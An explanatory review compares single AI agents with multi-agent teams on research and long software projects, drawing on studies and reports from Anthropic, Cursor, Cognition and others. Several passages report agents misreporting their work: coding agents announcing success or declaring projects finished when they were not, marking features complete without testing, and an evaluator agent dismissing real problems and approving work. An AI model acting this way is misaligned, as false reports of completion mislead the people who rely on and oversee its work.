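Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models within a centralised team. On web research, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers in all three model families, scoring 42% against 37% for Claude, 23% against 18% for Gemini and 21% against 19% for GPT-5. Each gap is small for a test of 100 tasks, but together they give little support to the idea that the top agent most needs the better model. Wu and colleagues, however, had found a modest advantage for enlarging the planner.

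### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic is far more positive about orchestrators in its June 2025 account of its research product. Its team, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. In one test, the systems had to identify all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the list among its workers and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

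This task is very easy to divide, because looking up one company's board does not depend on looking up another's. It resembles the financial questions on which Kim and colleagues found their largest gains. Anthropic's warning about tasks with many dependencies also fits the losses on PlanCraft, so the two groups largely agree about which tasks suit a team.

The two studies differ more on how much the structure itself contributes. With equal compute, Kim and colleagues' orchestrator did not improve web research results on average, while Anthropic's team of agents probably used several times as many tokens as its single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, the number of tokens accounted for 80% of the variation in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised that only to 95%.

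The correlation between tokens and scores doesn't show that a single agent with the same number of tokens would have caught up. Its context might have filled first. Anthropic presents separate contexts as a way to use more tokens than one agent can handle. If that's right, extra compute is the purpose of the structure as well as a confounding factor. A good test would compare the team with a single agent that looks up one company at a time, saves the names and then resets its context. That agent could use as many tokens as the team, though it would take longer. Anthropic reports no such comparison.

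Teams have a clearer advantage in speed. Running three to five workers at once, each using several tools in parallel, cut research time by up to 90% on complex requests. For accuracy, a better model may help more than extra tokens. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

Anthropic's early teams also broke down, with some agents searching endlessly for sources that did not exist and some distracting each other with constant updates. Anthropic responded by adding instructions on how much effort to use, such as one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, or two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison. A limit on tool calls would restrain a single agent just as well. Anthropic doesn't say how often the endless searches happened before or after it added these instructions.

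### Single agents with the same budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five kinds of team under the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required several linked facts, and the models had no tools. In one team, a sequential pipeline, a planner split the question into steps and a separate worker handled each one. The table gives average accuracy for four models on two sets of questions.

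| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Pipeline with a planner | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams beat the single agent only at a budget of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At larger budgets, the planner's pipeline scored about four points below the single agent, while debate nearly matched it. In a closer analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pipeline wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent under the same token limit but answered fewer questions correctly.

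Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If C is all the information the single agent has and M is a message written from C, then M can't contain more information about the correct answer than C does. A team that works from messages can therefore never do better than an ideal agent that reads all of C.

Real agents use their context imperfectly, and a team can beat a single agent that uses its context badly without contradicting the theorem. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text given to Qwen3-30B. The single agent was still ahead when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but the pipeline was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic never put the pipeline ahead. These results support context isolation only when the context is badly corrupted. A long run full of failed attempts and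 false beliefs may corrupt the context that badly, but nobody has shown that it does the same damage as random tokens.

Their error analysis also found drift inside the pipeline. With Gemini, the single agent was right and the pipeline wrong on 124 questions, while the reverse was true on 72. On many of the 124, the pipeline pursued too many people and places and drifted from the question. In 23 of them, it found the correct answer but left it out of its final answer.

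Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for the same effect of compute in nine published studies, including those by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela. Teams beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the baseline was several independent answers combined by a method such as voting. Against baselines that sampled several answers or had a matched budget, teams did not score higher in 74% of comparisons and scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. These figures probably overstate how often teams lose in general, because six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits.

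Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment illustrates how isolating agents can hurt their performance. Five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, each received part of the evidence needed to choose among four candidates, and then debated. They chose correctly 18% of the time, worse than guessing, and used about 23,600 tokens. One copy that received all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. In 94% of cases, at least one agent in the team left out some of the evidence that it alone had seen. The task deliberately made the shared evidence favour a wrong candidate, and a stronger model might have pooled the facts better.

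## Planner and worker agents on software projects lasting hours or days

In the equal-compute comparison, a single agent had to stop after ten steps. Software companies have let teams of agents work for days or weeks, and some have described in detail what went wrong. Their accounts cover the long runs that controlled experiments leave out. But these companies sell agents, and they rarely tested a single agent on the same project.

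### Twenty agents sharing one file

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, tried to have agents write a web browser from scratch. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Wilson Lin (2026) describes the designs that failed. He started with a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote a plan, and he kept telling it to continue. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing, got stuck on difficult details and often announced success when it was nowhere near finished.

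OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed instructions more precisely, and Lin's software could use them to build a simple browser that didn't run JavaScript. Lin told Willison that single agents were already making good progress when he tried running several together. Cursor seems to have turned to teams of agents mainly for speed, after better models had dealt with some of the breakdowns.

The first team had no manager, and its agents were of equal rank. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or edited the file without it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as one to three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

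Cursor then replaced the lock with a rule that rejected an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin explained in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that no agent took responsibility for the whole project, and work continued for long periods without progress. Each change may have been sensible, so this looks more like a group losing sight of its goal than a meltdown.

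### Planners above workers

Cursor's next design was a hierarchy. A planner set out the work, an orchestrator (which Cursor calls the executor) handed tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another cycle with fresh contexts. This solved many of the coordination problems. But every cycle waited for its slowest worker, and because the planning came first, agents that went in a bad direction couldn't correct course until the next cycle.

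Lin then merged the planner and the orchestrator into one agent that ran continuously. It paused at random, stopped launching workers, did the coding itself and claimed the work was finished when it wasn't. He blames the number of jobs it had, including planning, research, handing out tasks, reviewing and merging code, and deciding when to stop. In his final design, the planners do no coding. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and can give part of it to a sub-planner, which can divide its part again.

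This is the best evidence in Cursor's account that a separate planner prevents breakdowns, because the top agent had clearly malfunctioned without one. But it is an engineer's impression of successive versions, and Cursor gives no count of how often each version failed.

In the final design, each worker has its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, it sends a single report to the planner that requested the task. The report covers the work done, any departures from the task, and the worker's findings and concerns. The planner can then revise its plan.

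Cursor also removed some of the supervision. It dropped the judge because agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion, and an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. It also stopped requiring every commit (a saved change) to be free of errors. Under that rule, one typo could stop the whole system while many agents got in each other's way rushing to fix it. Lin says the error rate stayed small and steady without the rule, and he recommends a clean-up pass before release.

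The browser agents ran for about a week without human intervention and wrote more than a million lines of code. In another project, agents spent three weeks converting Cursor's own product from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the early automatic checks but still needed careful review. In January, Lin wrote that the system still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift, and that the wording of the agents' instructions mattered more than the model or the software around it.

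### What outsiders found in the browser

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote that the browser "kind of works", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*. But the programmer embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, got 34 errors when trying to compile the code into a program that runs. None of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly.

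The 100 commits in that check represent only about six minutes of work at the team's peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, and Cursor had chosen to tolerate errors between clean-ups. Still, Cursor had published no version that was known to work. A few days later, after Cursor had added build instructions, Willison got the browser running and reported in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that it displayed legible pages with visible glitches.

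Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the browser's code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which put it in the bottom 5% of the systems the company sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. The company sells the tool that produced these scores, and Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment. But the low scores cast some doubt on Lin's claim that new agents could still understand the code and make meaningful progress.

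The sceptical programmer then built a browser with a single agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that this took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million lines for Cursor's. The browser displayed Willison's blog almost correctly, apart from a missing image. The two projects aren't equivalent, because a skilled person directed the single agent throughout, in effect acting as the planner, and was aiming for a more basic browser. Still, the result shows that line count is a poor measure of what Cursor's agents achieved.

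### Decisions that other agents can't see

Cognition warned in 2025 against isolated workers like Cursor's, arguing that every action involves unstated decisions. For example, one agent might write code that saves the date of each sale while another writes code that adds up sales by day. Each has to choose a time zone. If they choose differently, sales near midnight end up on the wrong day, even though both agents followed their instructions and each piece of code works by itself.

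A more detailed plan can specify the time zone, but the planner would have to foresee every such choice. The agents' reports may not help either, because an agent won't report a choice it didn't notice making. On this view, a single agent that sees its own earlier actions is safer than several working at once.

Cursor's later work gives this objection some support. In July 2026, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compared the old team with a redesigned one. Both had to write a version of the database program SQLite in the language Rust, using only SQLite's 835-page manual, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor graded the results with a test suite that the agents didn't know about.

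Both teams had planners and workers, but the old one got out of control when it ran on the model Grok 4.5. Planners unaware of each other built the same component in different ways, and the project ended up with three separate packages for handling database queries. Changes by different agents clashed more than 70,000 times, and the rate was still rising when Cursor paused the run before the two-hour mark. These figures compare the two teams:

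| Measure | Old team | New team |
|---|---|---|
| Clashing changes, Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 in under 2 hours | under 1,000 in 4 hours |
| Clashes in the worst single file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the project, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of database code, Fable 5 as planner | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of database code, Opus 4.8 as planner | 19,013 | 4,645 |

The number of clashes is the closest thing to a count of breakdowns in any of these companies' accounts, although a clash is not the same as a meltdown. A hierarchy alone did not prevent clashes. The new team's planners have to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the project decide the same question. Agents record decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision includes a reference to its document, and the compiler checks that reference.

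Cursor now has a neutral agent merge conflicting changes, because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. It also added several kinds of reviewer, some that see a worker's whole record and others that see only the finished code, and built its own system for storing changes.

The agents still don't have the full view of each other's work that Cognition would prefer, but many of their decisions are now explicit. Cursor made all these changes together, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

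After four hours, the new team passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. With more time, every version of the new team passed them all. Cursor had also wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but even in the new team it went into runaway spirals unlike anything the other models produced. Lin thinks it was unusually sensitive to emphatic wording in its instructions, which he had no time to rewrite.

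The cost depended heavily on the models. Opus 4.8 as planner with Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, while GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding when frontier* attributes the gap in worker costs almost entirely to prices, but its own figures show that the GPT-5.5 team also used 14.7 billion tokens, compared with 2.6 billion for the Opus and Composer team. According to the same article, Composer performs about as well as GPT-5.5 on benchmarks.

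Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on their own, at costs of $5,153 and $20,057, but graded those runs only informally. The experiment therefore compares two hierarchies and can't show whether either works better than a single agent.

### Context resets and the models that needed them

Anthropic's first design for long coding projects relied more on a written record than on hierarchy. The company's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long project to one staffed by engineers working in shifts, who each arrive with no memory of the previous shift. The first agent prepares the project. In later sessions, a coding agent starts with an empty context, builds one feature and leaves a record for the next session.

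According to AI Engineer (2026), the first agent creates a feature list, a progress file, a start-up script and a version-control repository. The list shows whether each feature has passed its tests. Anthropic used a structured data format for the list because its models were less likely to overwrite structured data than ordinary text.

An outside summary, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists the failures the design was meant to prevent. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through, leaving broken code with no explanation. Later sessions saw that some work existed and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them properly. A reset alone would prevent none of these failures, and might cause a new session to declare the project finished too early. With the feature list and tests,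 a new session can see what is left to do and check whether a feature works.

The resets were meant to counter problems that appear as a model's context fills. In a 2026 account of its later designs, Anthropic says that models tend to lose coherence as this happens, and that some also show "context anxiety", wrapping up early as they approach what they take to be their limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that summarising its record was not enough, and Anthropic considered resets essential.

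Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing it, so Anthropic dropped the resets and let the agents run continuously, with automatic summaries when the context grew too long. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this as an example of how the software around a model is built on assumptions about the model's weaknesses, and how those assumptions can go out of date.

However, Cursor still needed resets in January 2026, when it used GPT-5.2 for runs that lasted weeks instead of hours. Neither company has published how often its agents broke down with and without resets, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the length of the run.

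### A planner, a builder and an evaluator

Anthropic's 2026 design has three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Anthropic told the planner to leave out detailed technical instructions, because a mistake in those would spread to everything built on them. A builder, which Anthropic calls the generator, writes the program one feature at a time. An evaluator clicks through the running program in a browser as a user would and sends the work back if it fails any of four criteria.

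Before work starts on each feature, the builder and the evaluator agree on what will count as done. The agreement for one stage of a game-making program had 27 criteria. Agreeing in advance gives the evaluator a fixed standard, so the builder can't quietly settle for less when the work gets hard.

Anthropic gave the same one-sentence request for a game maker to this three-agent system and to a single agent, both running on Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The game in the three-agent version was playable, although one level had a wall that the player couldn't jump over. The three-agent system cost over 20 times as much.

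This comparison rests on one run of each system, judged by the engineer who designed the more expensive one. The single agent also worked from the original sentence, while the builder had a specification with 16 features. Giving a single agent that specification, the same browser and a larger budget would have been a fairer test. The broken controls were an ordinary bug that anyone might have found by playing the game, and Anthropic doesn't say that the single agent looped or lost its goal.

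The evaluator also needed a lot of help. In early runs, it found real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work, much as Seymour Cash approved Claudius's exceptions. Anthropic's engineer read its logs and rewrote its instructions over several rounds until its judgement was acceptable. The engineer found this far easier than making the builder critical of its own work. Unlike Cash, the evaluator can test the product directly instead of relying on another agent's account. Even so, InfoQ (2026) notes that people remain important for setting up the evaluator and checking its quality.

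Anthropic first tried to simplify the system drastically, but the results got worse and Anthropic couldn't tell why. It then removed one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the builder no longer needed to divide its work into stages and worked coherently for over two hours. Anthropic moved the evaluator to the end of the build and concluded that it was an unnecessary expense for tasks the new model could do reliably by itself. It kept the planner, because without one the builder started coding immediately and produced a program with fewer features.

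By this account, the planner helps mainly by getting the builder to attempt more, which is useful but quite different from keeping an agent coherent.

The simplified system built a music-production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found on its first check that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and on its second that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. An agent reading only the builder's progress report could easily miss such gaps.

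Repeated criticism can also make good work worse. In an earlier web design experiment, Anthropic ran 5 to 15 rounds of building and evaluation, and the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Checkpoints, which could rescue some runs from coherence collapse, would at least preserve the better version, though no automatic test can determine which design looks best.

### Whether the hierarchy or the shared files help

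The developers usually describe adding planners and written records together. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the records from a hierarchy to test the effect. Their system, AiScientist, turns a research paper or a competition task into a working machine-learning program in runs of up to 24 hours. In one competition, it ran 74 rounds of experiments over 23 hours and was still finding improvements late in the run.

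An orchestrator sends brief instructions to specialist agents that read the paper, set priorities, write the code or run experiments. The specialists save their findings in shared files. Some are logs that agents can add to but not rewrite, while others, such as plans, have a current version and a history. The orchestrator reads short summaries and an index of the files, so it doesn't have to keep the whole project in its context.

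Chen and colleagues tested AiScientist on PaperBench, which scores attempts to reproduce 20 research papers, and on 22 machine-learning competitions from MLE-Bench Lite. These results all use the model GLM-5:

| System | PaperBench score | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|---|
| Best competing system | 22.58 | 65.15% |
| AiScientist without the shared files | 27.32 | 50.00% |
| AiScientist | 33.73 | 81.82% |

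Removing the files lowered AiScientist's PaperBench score by 6.41 points, more than half of its 11.15-point lead. On MLE-Bench Lite, the system won medals in 11 of the 22 competitions without the files, down from 18 with them. It still produced valid entries and won about as many bronze medals, but far fewer silver and gold ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the files mainly help with later improvements, when an agent needs to know what earlier attempts found.

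The evidence for the hierarchy is mixed. Without the files, AiScientist still beat the best competing system on PaperBench, but it did 15 points worse than the best one in the competitions. Chen and colleagues point out that it won more medals than a simpler system without a hierarchy. But those systems differ from AiScientist in many other ways, and nobody ran a single agent with AiScientist's files.

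That missing test matters because a hierarchy may need shared files more than a single agent does. When AiScientist calls a specialist a second time, the specialist has only its instructions and the files, whereas a single agent would still have at least part of its own history. The loss of 6.41 points may therefore partly reflect a problem that dividing the work created, like the drop in HiMAP-Travel's score without its monitor.

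More computation doesn't explain AiScientist's lead on PaperBench. AiScientist cost $12.20 per paper. A competing agent that worked for many more rounds cost $54.90 and scored 22.37, slightly less than a basic agent that cost $4.90 and scored 22.58. AiScientist beat the better of these two agents on all 20 papers, and did so again with a second model, Gemini 3 Flash.

The files seem to work where the scratchpads tested by Khanal and colleagues failed, perhaps because each file has a set purpose and agents look up only what they need. Testing also seems to matter, since AiScientist's better runs spent more steps checking their results and fewer on new experiments than its worse runs. This correlation doesn't show that testing caused the better results, because a run that gets a good program early has more time left to check it.

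### Porting Bun

In a much larger recent commercial project, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. The Decoder reports that 64 copies of the model wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. It gives no figures for loops or discarded work, and there was no comparison with a single agent.

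Porting an existing program is also easier to divide than writing a new one. The old code already settles many of the design questions that Cursor's planners answered in conflicting ways, so it serves as a detailed written plan that every agent can read. Cursor's browser agents had to settle many more of those questions themselves. Agents porting a program can also test the new version against the old one, because both should behave the same way on the same input.
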